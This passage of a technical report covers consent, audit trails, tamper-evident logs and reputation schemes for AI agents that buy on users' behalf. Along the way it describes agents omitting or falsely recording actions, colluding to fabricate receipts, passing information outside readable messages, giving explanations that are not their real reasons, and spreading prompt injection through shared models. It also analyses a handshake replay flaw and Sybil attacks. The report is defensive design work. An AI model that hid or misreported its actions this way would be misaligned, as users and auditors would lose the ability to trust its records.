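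Another option is to reuse the user's earlier decisions. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that lets an action proceed if it falls within a boundary the user has already accepted. This covered 41.9% of tool calls, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash to ordinary prompts. When ConLeash and a language model differed on whether to ask for consent, all 16 preferred ConLeash's decision. ConLeash reduced interruptions and satisfied users, but these results don't show whether it also reduced harmful actions.

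The identity company iProov has released software that checks for a live face before an important action. This makes it much harder for an agent to approve its own request. It doesn't help the camera buyer, who was present and did approve the $80 limit.

### A language for what the user wants

The unsolved problem is to design a language for intentions that users understand and machines can check. Developers can already add constraints to AP2 by defining a name, data format and evaluation procedure for each one. A "delivered by Friday" constraint would have to specify a time zone and whether a parcel left with a neighbor counts. The merchant could then sign a promised delivery date, and software could compare it with the user's deadline before payment. Checking whether the merchant kept the promise would require a later delivery record.

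A new constraint is safe to introduce because AP2 treats a constraint as failed if the verifier doesn't recognize it. But it becomes useful slowly, as merchants adopt it. Merchants that haven't adopted the delivery rule would send the user back to approve the order herself, and if many constraints work this way, she will be answering constant prompts again.

"Good" is harder to turn into a rule. An agent could translate it into a minimum customer rating, but merchants can manipulate ratings, and a highly rated shoe may not fit. A list of shoe models chosen by the user is more reliable and leaves the agent less to do. For some purchases, it may be best for software to enforce the price and delivery date and for the user to pick from three pairs.

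Researchers could test whether people understand a mandate by showing them one with a set of possible orders, asking which orders it permits, and comparing their answers with the software's. The dangerous errors are orders that the software accepts but participants expected it to reject. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers a useful design for a longer test. Its participants supervise an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day, and either approve each action, let the assistant decide when to ask, or set standing rules first. A shopping version could add merchants that try to widen the user's limits.

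The same test could compare ways of displaying a mandate. One promising display would show the worst purchase that the constraints allow. For the camera, ordinary code could work out "$80, paid to any seller" from the mandate and show it before the user signs, without relying on the merchant's explanation. For the shoes, the code could show the highest price and the latest delivery date, but it could not calculate which permitted pair she would like least.

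## The proposed IETF audit architecture: keeping records across organizations

AP2's mandates preserve what a user signed before a purchase, but they don't record what several agents did between her request and the charge. In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT submitted an IETF draft meant to fill this gap.

The current version, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), gives an example similar to the trip in this report. A user asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Unless someone can connect the three companies' records, she can't tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

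### Four difficulties and two kinds of record

The authors also proposed a working group called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). The charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated names four difficulties, which the trip can illustrate:

- Attributing an action to a particular user, agent instance and delegation. C may know that B's company sent a charge, but not which of its agents did so or for whom.
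- Keeping sight of long or distributed work. If B watches fares for a week, no single system sees the whole job.
- Recording authority consistently. A may log the spending limit that it gave B, while B logs only that it had a valid token.
- Exchanging and checking records between companies, which have no common way to do either.

The charter divides an agent's interactions into user-facing ones, such as prompts, conversations and approvals, and system-facing ones, such as tool calls and handing work to other agents. A conventional payment log contains only system-facing interactions, so it can show that a charge went through but not that the user had asked for something else.

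Permissions can also change while an agent works, and under the charter, records should capture these changes. Suppose the user raises A's spending limit from $700 to $900 at 10:05. An $850 purchase at 10:04 exceeded the limit then in force, but an investigator who looks only at the current settings would think it was allowed.

The group would have produced an architecture, standard formats for audit records, extensions that let protocols such as HTTP and OAuth carry audit information, and deployment advice. It would not have set auditing policies, so laws or contracts would still have to determine who must keep records, for how long, and who may read them.

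### What happened to the proposal

On May 22 Kühlewind requested a "birds of a feather" session at the IETF's July meeting to discuss forming the group. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) estimates that about 100 people would attend. The request lists OAuth, WIMSE and other existing standards as building blocks, and names a data model for the records as the only entirely new piece.

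The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on July 6, and the request's history includes no explanation. The IETF held five such sessions in July, three of them about agents, so the subject wasn't the obstacle.

The draft is still active but expires in March 2027 unless it is renewed. It remains an individual draft without a working group. The first version was called *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, and the September 7 revision dropped "AI" from the title. The draft now describes a general system for auditing complicated chains of delegated work, with AI agents as the main use.

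Meanwhile, other people are writing their own record formats. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents in late November, and 15 of them have agents in the title. Those 15 include an "agent action capsule", an "open action record", "AI-agent action receipts" and "agent execution evidence". If A's company adopted one of these and B's company another, an investigator would have to translate between them, which is the problem AUDIT was supposed to prevent.

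### What A, B and C write down

The draft proposes four types of record. Interaction records cover conversations, including those between agents. Action records cover calls to tools and services. Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, and authorization transition records show when permissions changed.

Suppose the traveler asks for a refundable ticket and receives a non-refundable one. The companies might have these records:

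| Record | Written by | Type | Contents | Follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | A | Interaction | "Refundable flight to New York, up to $700" | |
| a2 | A | Authorization transition | The user's approval lets A spend up to $700 | a1 |
| a3 | A | Delegation | B may spend up to $650 on a flight | a2 |
| b1 | B | Interaction | The task as B received it | a3 |
| b2 | B | Action | B asks C to charge $640 | b1 |
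| c1 | C | Action | The request as C received it, and the charge | b2 |

An investigator would look for where "refundable" disappeared. It is in a1 but missing from a3. If b1 doesn't contain it either, A probably never passed it on. If b1 does contain it, B received the condition and bought the wrong ticket. C received only the amount, so its record can't show where the condition was lost, but it can show whether B reported the charge correctly.

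In the draft's format, c1 might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "c1",
  "trace_id": "trip-7f3a",
  "parent_id": "b2",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T18:02:11Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "agent-b" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "user-4821" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "agent-c",
    "operation": "charge_card"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["user-4821", "agent-a", "agent-b"]
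}
```

The field names are placeholders. The draft's examples have no field for an amount or currency, so a payment service would need to add both.

The draft assigns interaction records to the user, but few travelers will keep their own. In practice A's app would write a1, so the evidence of what the traveler asked for would come from a company that may be at fault. A screen outside A's control, such as AP2's trusted surface, would be a better place to record the request.

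Kühlewind and Birkholz recognize the same problem for agents. They write that an agent can produce useful logs of its own activity, but that these logs alone won't convince a third party. They want an independent auditing service to put the records in a standard form, sign them and store them. They also allow a simpler arrangement in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the other agent. A would then hold copies of b1 and b2, so B couldn't quietly rewrite them later.

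### Joining records from three companies

If all three companies follow the draft, the investigator can easily join the records by collecting everything with the trace identifier "trip-7f3a" and following each parent identifier back to the previous event. This gives the order of events even if the companies' clocks aren't synchronized. Each agent passes the identifiers to the next agent in a web header or in the access token.

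Programs inside large companies already pass trace identifiers to each other, commonly using the W3C Trace Context web standard. The draft would extend this to identities, delegation and permissions. At the IETF session on agent communication in July, Brian Trammell noted that trace identifiers work in closed environments but not in open ones (IETF minutes). A company can require all its own programs to forward an identifier, but A's company can't make B do so. B could drop the identifier by accident, or reuse an old one to make the charge appear to belong to another trip.

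A2A has identifiers for contexts, tasks and artifacts, which would help to match A's records with B's. They stop helping if B reaches C over MCP and doesn't copy them into the call. The investigator then has to find other links:

1. Token identifiers. If B and C both logged the identifier of the access token, the authorization server can confirm which user and agents it was for.
2. Message hashes. If B hashed the request it sent and C hashed the request it received, equal hashes show that they are the same message. This fails if a server in between reformatted the request.
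3. Business references. A booking number or charge number may appear in both companies' records.
4. Time and amount. This is the weakest link, because unrelated events can match.

Suppose C processes 50 charges per second and its clock may differ from B's by up to two seconds in either direction. About 200 charges fall within that four-second window. If one charge in 1,000 is for exactly $640, there is about an 18% chance that the window contains at least one other $640 charge (1 − e⁻⁰·² ≈ 0.18). A match on amount and time may be good enough to start an inquiry, but not to decide who pays.

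Records may also differ in format. B may write "640.00 USD" where C writes 64000 cents, and they may use different names for the same agent. Software can convert the amounts, but it needs a reliable list to match the names. The delegation chain can also appear both as a simple list, which the draft keeps for tracing, and as nested actor claims in OAuth tokens. If the two disagree, the token is better evidence because an authorization server signed it. The draft leaves the method for reconciling them to future work.

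### Making changes visible

An investigator also needs to know that nobody edited the records after the dispute began. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each new entry depends on all the earlier ones. If H is a hash function and rₙ is the nth record, the log computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, H(rₙ))

Changing record 3 changes h₃ and every value after it. Anyone who saved the latest value before the change can detect the change by repeating the calculation. But if nobody outside B's company had saved a value, the company could rewrite the whole chain undetected.

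A hash chain is also slow to check. To prove that an early record belongs to a chain of about a million entries, the log has to supply the hashes of nearly all the later records. At 32 bytes each, that is about 34 megabytes.

A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. The log hashes each record, then hashes neighboring results together in pairs until only one value, the root, is left. With eight records, it first combines h₁ and h₂ into h₁₂, h₃ and h₄ into h₃₄, and so on. It then combines these into h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and finally into the root, which the log's operator signs.

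Suppose c1 is the third record. To prove that it is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. This is an inclusion proof, and the investigator checks it as follows:

1. Hash c1 to get h₃.
2. Combine h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. Combine h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄.
4. Combine h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈ to get the root.
5. Check the operator's signature on that root.

The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, so doubling the number of records adds one hash. It needs 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a log with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records, and 30 hashes (960 bytes) for a log with about a billion.

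The operator must also show that it has only added records to the log since the last check. A consistency proof does this by connecting an old root to a new one. Suppose the investigator saved the root h₁₂₃₄ when the log had four records, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies h₅₆₇₈, and the investigator combines it with the saved root. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are unchanged and in the same order. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof for a million entries never needs more than 21.

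*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, made this kind of log an IETF standard in June 2026. The standard, SCITT, came from work on software supply chains, but the log accepts signed statements on any subject. A company submits a signed record to a transparency service, which checks the signature, applies its own admission rules, adds the record and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone who knows the service's public key can check the receipt offline. Kühlewind and Birkholz want agents' important records to go into such a log.

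Registration protects a record only from the moment it enters the log. If B's company submits its records once an hour, it has up to an hour to rewrite them. The draft calls for registration before a record leaves the system that produced it, or as soon as the network allows.

### Two versions of one log

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, showing the traveler one that contains c1 and the investigator one that doesn't. Every inclusion and consistency proof would be valid within its own version, so neither person would notice unless they compared roots.

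Independent witnesses compare roots for users. Each witness stores the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs only if the new root extends the old one. Users accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If a log has n witnesses and users require k signatures, two conflicting versions can both be accepted only if at least 2k − n witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness can be enough. A threshold of four raises the minimum to three dishonest witnesses, but the log then can't publish an accepted root if two witnesses are offline.

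Birkholz and colleagues require transparency services to present a single history to everyone, but the required receipts prove only that a record is in the log. Support for consistency proofs is optional, so a receipt by itself doesn't show that other people see the same log. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering records with several transparency services where the risk justifies it and checking that the services agree. This is stronger than relying on one operator, though each extra service also receives some information about the transaction.

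These proofs are unlikely to slow agents down much. The trip's six receipts, each with a 640-byte proof and a 64-byte signature, total just over 4 kilobytes. Kühlewind and Birkholz report no measurements of their architecture, but AttestMCP's checks on each message added little to a model's response time. Waiting for a distant log or for witnesses would take longer, although an agent can often do other work in the meantime. An experiment with three real companies' systems would be more informative.

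### Events that nobody recorded

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever its users put in it. If B secretly sends the traveler's passport number to a subcontractor and doesn't record the transfer, the log will contain no evidence of it. If B records that it compared 40 fares when it looked at only one, the log will preserve that false statement.

Birkholz and colleagues say that transparency makes people accountable for the dishonest statements they sign but doesn't prevent those statements. This works best when someone who knows the truth reads the log. For example, in September 2015 Google used Certificate Transparency, an older system of public logs for website certificates, to discover that Symantec had created a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Google could recognize the problem because it knew which certificates it had requested. Nobody has comparable knowledge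 to check B's claim about the 40 fares.

Omissions are harder to find because the investigator has to know what should be there. Zheng and Zhang's rule, which requires at least as many audit records as messages, isn't enough to catch them. Suppose B and C exchange six messages, one of which is the $640 charge. B can satisfy the rule by writing six records, two for the same harmless status request and none for the charge.

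A better rule would require a separate record for each message, containing that message's hash. B and C could also number their messages, so that a gap between 3 and 5 would show that message 4 is missing. Numbering would reveal a missing final message only if they end with a signed total, because no later message follows it. Neither numbering nor matching helps if B uses a channel the investigator doesn't know about, such as an ordinary email to the subcontractor.

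An investigator can reduce this risk by collecting evidence that B doesn't control. C's records show charges, the airline's show bookings, and a network gateway can show which outside machines B contacted. If C has a charge that B's log lacks, the omission is obvious. But Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among all the parties.

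### Receipts that both sides sign

B and C can make omissions harder by signing for each message. These receipts differ from the ones a transparency service issues, because they come from the parties to the transaction:

1. B signs the request to charge $640, along with a message number and the time.
2. C checks the request, charges the card, and signs a receipt containing the request's hash and the result.
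3. B signs C's receipt and returns it.
4. Each company keeps a copy and registers its hash in a log.

If B later deletes the charge from its records, C can produce B's signature. If C claims that B requested only $600, B can produce C's signature. Either company can prove what the other signed without access to that company's internal systems.

One party has to sign first, and the other can then withhold its signature. For example, C could charge the card and then refuse to send the receipt. B would still have its own signed request, but it couldn't prove that C received it, and it couldn't tell a refusal from a network failure. No exchange between two parties alone can guarantee that either both get the other's signature or neither does. An independent service could deliver the messages and certify their delivery, but it could then see who deals with whom, and payments would stop if it failed.

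Collusion is the other main weakness. B and C could agree to leave out a transaction or invent one, and every signature on the invented receipt would be valid. A company that operates both agents could do the same on its own. Sending a copy to A at the time would help if A's company is independent and somebody checks the copies.

A receipt also doesn't show whether the user wanted the purchase. B and C may both have signed accurately for a $640 ticket that she didn't want. An investigator who uses the signatures months later still needs a dated record of who owned each key, which was missing in the Muse case.

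### Recording a decision that nobody can repeat

Suppose b1 contains the word "refundable" but B bought the non-refundable ticket anyway. An investigator who wants to know why can't rely on rerunning B's model, because sampling may produce a different choice and the provider may have since replaced the model. The AUDIT charter calls for recording an agent's circumstances as they arise, because an agent's behavior isn't fully predefined.

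The most useful approach is probably to save what went into the model and what came out:

| B saves | The investigator can check | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's complete input | Whether B saw a refundable fare | Why the model passed over it |
| The model's name, version and settings | What B says it used | Whether the provider really ran that version |
| The output, including tool calls | Which fare the model chose | Whether it would usually choose the same one |
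| Rule checks and approvals | What allowed the purchase to proceed | Whether the rule was sensible |
| Reasoning text, if the model exposes it | What the model wrote before it acted | Whether that text describes the real cause |

The input deserves priority because it would show which mistake B made. If the search results contained no refundable fare, B should have asked the traveler. If they contained one for $620, B ignored a clear condition. Provenance labels on the input would also show whether a sentence from an airline's page had influenced the purchase. Hardware attestation could support the second row in some cases. The draft suggests also recording when attestation is absent, so that an investigator knows that only B's own statement supports the claim about the software.

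Reasoning text is weaker evidence because a model can give a plausible explanation that isn't the real reason for its choice. Agents may also convey information to each other that doesn't appear in their readable messages.

Repeating the decision can still be useful if the model remains available. The investigator could run the model 100 times on the saved input. If it buys the non-refundable ticket 97 times, B had a predictable fault that its operator could have found by testing. If it does so once, the purchase was more likely a rare failure. Neither result shows exactly what happened on the day, but they may lead to different conclusions about how careful the operator was.

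Storing complete inputs takes far more space than storing the cryptographic data. An input of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 kilobytes of text, so 50 model calls could require 20 megabytes for one trip. Successive inputs mostly repeat each other, so B can save much of this space by storing only the new text and a list of what each call included.

B doesn't have to show its inputs to A. It can register a hash of each decision record when it makes the decision and keep the contents private. In a dispute, B gives the record to an arbitrator, who checks it against the hash. B can't substitute a different record, but it can claim to have lost the original, and then the hash proves only that a record existed. A contract could treat a missing record as evidence against B, which would give B a reason to keep its records.

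### What the records give away

An audit trail for a trip can contain the traveler's messages, passport number, budget and movements. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want formats that let companies put only a hash in the shared log and keep the contents elsewhere. They also suggest encrypting sensitive parts so that only a particular auditor can read them.

As with AP2's order hashes, a secret random value must be added to each record before hashing so that nobody can guess the record's contents from its hash. Without that value, a record made up of a standard sentence and an amount below $1,000 has only 100,000 possible hashes.

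Even a hash that fully hides its input shows that something happened at a certain time. The trace identifier can show roughly how many steps the job had, and the delegation chain names the agents that took part. From this information, a competitor could learn which suppliers A's company uses, and C could link a traveler's purchases. The draft proposes using a different identifier for each service, or replacing the chain with an opaque code when a request leaves a company.

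The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires companies to keep personal data in these records no longer than necessary, and gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. Erasing an entry from an append-only log breaks the log's proofs. But if the log holds only a hash of the contents combined with a random value, the company can delete the contents and the random value, and nobody can practically connect the remaining hash to the traveler. Whether that fully satisfies the law may depend on the case. The right to erasure has an exception for legal claims, but a company that deletes its records on schedule may do so before a customer notices the problem.

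Other rules give companies reason to keep more records. The draft cites the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on corporate accounting, and the EU's payment services directive as reasons companies need to show who authorized a transaction. A payment service may need to keep the amount and the approval for years, but it rarely has such a reason to keep the whole conversation. Separate retention periods for transaction details and conversations would meet both needs better than a single period for the whole trail.

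Hiding the identifiers also makes the investigator's work harder. If A's company replaces the delegation chain with an opaque code, only that company can say which user and agents the code stands for. If A is under suspicion, its company could refuse to answer or claim that the list matching codes to identities is gone. To guard against this, the company could leave an encrypted copy of the list with an independent party, which would release it only under agreed conditions. But the companies would have to choose that party before anything went wrong, and companies whose agents met seconds ago have had no chance to do so.

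## Two proposals for passing trust from agent to agent

Audit records help after something has gone wrong. Before A hands a task to an agent it has never used, it has to decide whether to rely on that agent, and it may have little to go on except another agent's opinion. Suppose A has booked many flights through B and now needs a hotel. B recommends D, a hotel agent, and A must work out how far to trust D.

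A's good experience with B on flights is weak evidence that B is a good judge of hotel agents. A also needs to trust that D is the agent B meant (identity), will book the right room (competence), and won't sell the traveler's passport number (good conduct). Competence doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a fraudster's agent could book every room correctly and still copy the passport numbers.

Sharing opinions is worth some trouble because it deters cheating. Loiseau (2016) describes a game in *Network Economics* in which players meet at random and each can gain by cheating a partner once. If everyone can see who has cheated, honesty is stable as long as players value the next round at least half as much as the current one. If players remember only their own partners, the minimum rises from one half to 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of other players. With 1,000 agents it is 0.9995, so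 even a slightly impatient agent would cheat.

### Identity cards with built-in limits

*InterSAGE*, a protocol design from August 2026, gives each agent a card that lists its identifier, its public key and the largest set of permissions it may ever use, S_max. A central registry signs the card after checking the developer's key, a hash of the code, the operator's login and where the agent runs. Different parties control these facts, so someone who steals the operator's login still can't run other code under D's name.

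When A contacts D, each looks up the other's card, checks that it is valid, and signs a random number to prove that it holds the matching private key. Their software then works out what the session may do:

S_session = S_policy ∩ S_max(A) ∩ S_max(D)

S_policy is the set of permissions that D's own rules allow. For example, a rule may let D deal only with certain developers. The session gets the permissions that appear in all three sets.

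Here, authority passes from one agent to another only when an agent creates a helper, so B's recommendation has no effect. The helper's card can't hold more permissions than its parent's card or outlast it. Revoking the parent's card revokes every card below it. A helper must also belong to the same customer account as its parent, so B can't issue a card to another company's agent. Trust falls only when a card expires, or when someone revokes it or replaces it with a narrower one.

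Under this formula, if A's card doesn't include permission to book rooms, the session excludes booking rooms, even though that is what A wants from D. Hardt raised the same objection to strict subset rules.

The handshake also looks unsafe when agents connect directly. As published, each side signs its own random number and not the other's. Any agent that has connected to D before therefore holds a signed answer that it could replay to A. Each number is meant to be used only once, but A can't know which ones D has already used elsewhere. The usual remedy is for each side to sign the other's number. Formal analysis might have caught this. *InterSAGE* claims to prove its security properties, but it leaves formal verification, performance measurements and simulated attacks to later work.

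### A score for each agent and a threshold for each task

*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes a trust score that rises and falls with an agent's work. A central service computes the score from the agent's speed, cost and use of model tokens, reports from monitoring software, and how often the agent's zero-knowledge proofs are valid. Such a proof shows that a message obeys a rule, for example that a deposit is below $200, without revealing the message. The service stores the scores on a blockchain that the participants share.

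When a task arrives, the agent coordinating the work judges how risky it is and sets a threshold. Looking up a hotel's opening hours might require a score of 0.5, and paying a deposit 0.9. If D's score falls below a minimum for the whole network, a program on the blockchain revokes D's credentials, and D can't open new connections. D might still connect during the short delay before every participant sees the revocation.

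This design, from October 2026, can reduce trust gradually, but it has no formula for the score. The choice matters because most of the indicators measure efficiency. If the service takes a plain average of the five, and D gets 1.0 on four of them but 0.2 from the monitoring software, D's score is 0.84, which is enough for any task with a threshold of 0.8. Separate scores for competence and conduct, each with its own threshold, would prevent speed from making up for suspicious behavior. Valid proofs don't establish good conduct either, since Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious result can pass if it obeys the rule.

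| What A must trust | Evidence in *InterSAGE* | Evidence in the threshold design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D's identity | A card signed by the registry | A signed credential and a key listed on the blockchain |
| D's competence | Signed skill credentials | Speed, cost and other measurements of past work |
| D's conduct | Limits on permissions, and signed logs | Monitoring reports and valid proofs |
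| B's judgment of D | None | None |

The service also has to observe D at work, which is feasible inside one company or network. But A2A lets agents hide how they work, and D's company may not share its monitoring data. Budzyn and colleagues call their study primarily theoretical and have not tested the design.

### Averaging recommendations

Neither proposal uses B's opinion of D. EigenTrust, an older method designed for file-sharing networks, does. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, explains that it scales each agent's ratings so they add up to 1. If c(i, j) is the share of agent i's trust that goes to agent j, A's indirect trust in D is a weighted average of what other agents think of D:

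t(A, D) = Σₖ c(A, k) × c(k, D)

Suppose A gives 0.6 of its trust to B and 0.4 to another agent, E. If B gives D 0.5 of its trust and E gives D 0.1, D receives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. This is D's share of the available trust, not the probability that D will behave well. If D were the only agent B had rated positively, B would give D all its trust, 1.0, even if D's service was mediocre.

EigenTrust repeats the calculation with the opinions of friends of friends, and so on, until the scores stop changing. Each agent then has a single score that everyone shares. An attacker can try to distort these scores with a Sybil attack, by creating many identities that rate each other highly.

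### Why equal treatment fails

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of reputation rules can't fully resist this attack. Their theorem concerns rules with the following properties:

- Symmetry. Scores depend only on the pattern of ratings. If two agents swapped places in the pattern, they would swap scores.
- Nontriviality. The rule doesn't give every agent the same score.
- Rank-sybilproofness. Whatever the pattern of ratings, an agent can't use fake identities to catch up with or overtake an agent that ranked above it.

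The attacker may create identities and choose the ratings they give, but can't make honest agents rate those identities. Under these conditions, no rule has all three properties. According to Loiseau, this holds even if the attacker may add only one identity.

Tang sketches a proof in which agent D ranks below agent B. D creates a fake copy of every other agent, including B, and gives the copies the same ratings as the originals. D connects the real agents to the fake ones. The real B and the fake B now occupy identical positions, so a symmetric rule must give them the same score. D therefore controls an identity that ranks as high as B.

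The theorem doesn't mean that every attack is easy or profitable. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, point out that its standard of resistance is very strong, because a rule fails if an attacker can move up one place in even a single case. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that treat some agents differently from the start. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, note that EigenTrust breaks the symmetry by relying on a group of agents trusted in advance.

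The theorem doesn't apply to the two 2026 proposals because they don't compute scores from agents' ratings of each other. But they still need to limit fake identities. Under the threshold design, if D's owner can register a thousand agents, those agents could give each other easy tasks and build up excellent records.

### Starting from agents already known

Hopcroft and Sheldon suggest a rule that limits self-promotion. A walk starts at one agent and follows ratings at random from agent to agent, with a 15% chance at each step of starting over. D's reputation is the probability that the walk reaches D before starting over. The ratings D gives can't affect this probability, since they matter only after the walk has reached D. Fake identities help D only if walks can start from them, so an application can prevent this by starting every walk from agents it already knows. By contrast, under PageRank,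 Google's method for ranking web pages and the model for EigenTrust's calculation, a page can often triple or quadruple its score with the help of one partner.

Another approach, maximum flow, treats ratings as pipes of different widths and measures how much trust can flow from A to D. Adding fake agents behind D doesn't widen the pipes leading to D, but Stannat and colleagues show that each fake can score as high as D, so a thousand fakes can collect far more work than D earned. *MeritRank* (2022) assumes that fake identities will exist and aims to limit how much they gain.

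*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the flow idea to agents' payments. Its data cover 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days by about 163,000 buyers. To rate D for A, it looks for other buyers who have paid both D and a provider that A already uses. If A has paid B $5, and another buyer has paid B $2 and D $10, this route contributes $2, the smallest of the three amounts. D's owner can pose as that other buyer and pay D $10 at almost no cost, because the money comes back, but the owner loses the $2 paid to B.

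In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, raising a provider's rating cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a standard rule that recommends what similar buyers use. The ratings still had some use with this protection. The same version of the method ranked a buyer's next new provider first 23.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for ranking providers by their number of customers.

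Still, the average buyer in the data spent only about $37. If the 813 were typical, misleading one of them would cost about 20% of that, or $7.50, which is far less than the $180 hotel deposit in the earlier example. Payments also show only that buyers used a provider, not that they were satisfied. And the analysis assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers A already uses, so the limit no longer holds if B turns dishonest.

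### Three hops at 0.9

A simple way to pass trust along a chain of agents is to multiply the confidence at each link. If A is 90% sure of B, B is 90% sure of C, and C is 90% sure of D, the chain holds with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. This assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If the three agents being trusted run the same model, an injected text that defeats the model makes all three fail when they read it. The table shows what happens if each agent fails 10% of the time but some of the failures have a shared cause.

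| | Independent failures | Half of each agent's failures shared | All failures shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three work | 72.9% | 80.8% | 90% |
| All three fail | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

When agents fail on the same occasions, the whole chain is more likely to work than if they failed independently. But shared failures are dangerous when agents check each other. If A asks three agents whether D is honest, accepts D unless one objects, and each agent misses one fraud in ten, then all three will miss one fraud in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together.

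Both calculations use averages over ordinary work, so they don't measure the risk from a deliberate attack. If an attacker finds a text that defeats the shared model and can put it in front of every agent, the chance that the chain holds is close to zero, whatever its past record. A trust score should therefore come with information about which model the agent runs, and three recommendations from agents on the same model should count for little more than one.

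### How far one bad input spreads

In the CaMeL experiments described earlier, one planted database entry led a third agent to leak private data. Separating instructions from data at every handover stopped such attacks. The separation applies to every partner, including one with a perfect record.

Blocking all transfers between servers also reduced attacks in the AttestMCP tests, but many more tasks went unfinished. Neither experiment varied how much one agent trusted another, so they can't show whether a threshold of 0.9 contains an attack better than one of 0.6.

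Even an imperfect limit can stop an attack from spreading. If a compromised agent contacts n others and each obeys with probability p, it compromises n × p more on average, and the attack tends to die out when this number is below 1. MultiAgentDojo didn't measure obedience between agents, but if p were 36.1%, GPT-4.1's rate there without protection, an agent with ten contacts would compromise an average of 3.6 others, and one with two contacts would compromise 0.7. Reducing how many agents each one can instruct may therefore help as much as a better defense.

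Running agents on different models could also help, since an agent on a stronger model may ignore a text that compromises the others. Researchers could test these defenses directly by compromising one agent in a network of a hundred, varying how many agents share its model, and comparing trust thresholds with limits on contacts. They should count how many agents carry out the planted instruction and how many ordinary tasks still get done.

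### Newcomers and changed models

If D is new, it has no record. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites work by Friedman and Resnick explaining that this is hard to fix because when a cheater can easily return under a new name, everyone has to distrust newcomers, including honest ones. This distrust already costs people money. Tang cites a controlled experiment on eBay in which an established seller earned 8.1% more under its usual name than under new ones.

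The threshold design doesn't specify a starting score. Newcomers who start below the network's minimum can never join, but if they start above it, an expelled agent can return under a new identity with a better score. Loiseau suggests an entry fee, but it has to exceed what an agent can gain by cheating once. A fee that high for agents handling $640 fares would also keep out many honest small companies. Friedman and Resnick's alternative is a free pseudonym that nobody can replace, which requires an authority that knows who has already received one.

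A could also start D on tasks where little can go wrong, such as finding rooms that the traveler then books herself. D's owner might behave well for fifty small tasks in order to steal on the fifty-first. A should therefore raise the stakes slowly enough that D's good record is always worth more to its owner than what the owner could steal.

An old reputation can also mislead. Budzyn and colleagues describe agents that earn trust and then turn malicious after an update. Suppose D has done 990 of 1,000 jobs well, and a new model makes it fail half the time. If the score is an average over all jobs and the threshold is 95%, D will do about 89 more jobs, and fail about 44 of them, before its score falls below that. An average over the last 50 jobs would fall below the threshold after about six. But averaging over fewer jobs also lets a bad agent restore its reputation quickly.

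Resetting the score after every update would make D a newcomer each time, and D's company might then delay security fixes. A partial reset seems better, with a larger drop for a new model than for a corrected typo. The identity cards in *InterSAGE* contain a hash of the agent's code, which would reveal many updates, but not if D's model provider replaced the model on its own servers.

### Checking every request instead

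Many security engineers would avoid trust scores altogether and use zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request and gives no credit for earlier good behavior. For each request, D would have to show a valid identity, permission for that particular action and compliance with the user's limits. *InterSAGE* makes a good argument for this approach. If someone secretly widens an agent's permissions, a system based on behavior keeps trusting the agent until it misuses them, while a signed limit applies from the start.

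Strict checks should therefore decide authority. A high score shouldn't let D spend more than the traveler approved, since a score is only a guess about future behavior. But strict checks don't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds, and *InterSAGE* excludes the case in which a prompt injection causes that misuse. For example, D may need the traveler's passport number to register her at the hotel. Every request D makes for the number is valid, and if D later sells it, A receives no request that it could refuse.

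Checks also don't help A choose among the agents that pass them. Twenty hotel agents may pass every check, and some will be much better than others at finding a quiet room. A can use B's recommendation to rank these agents, or to limit a less trusted agent's permissions, such as by allowing only refundable bookings. If the recommendation is wrong, the traveler may get a bad room, but D still can't spend more than she allowed.

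## NIST's ten tenets and the IETF's votes: what standards bodies want next

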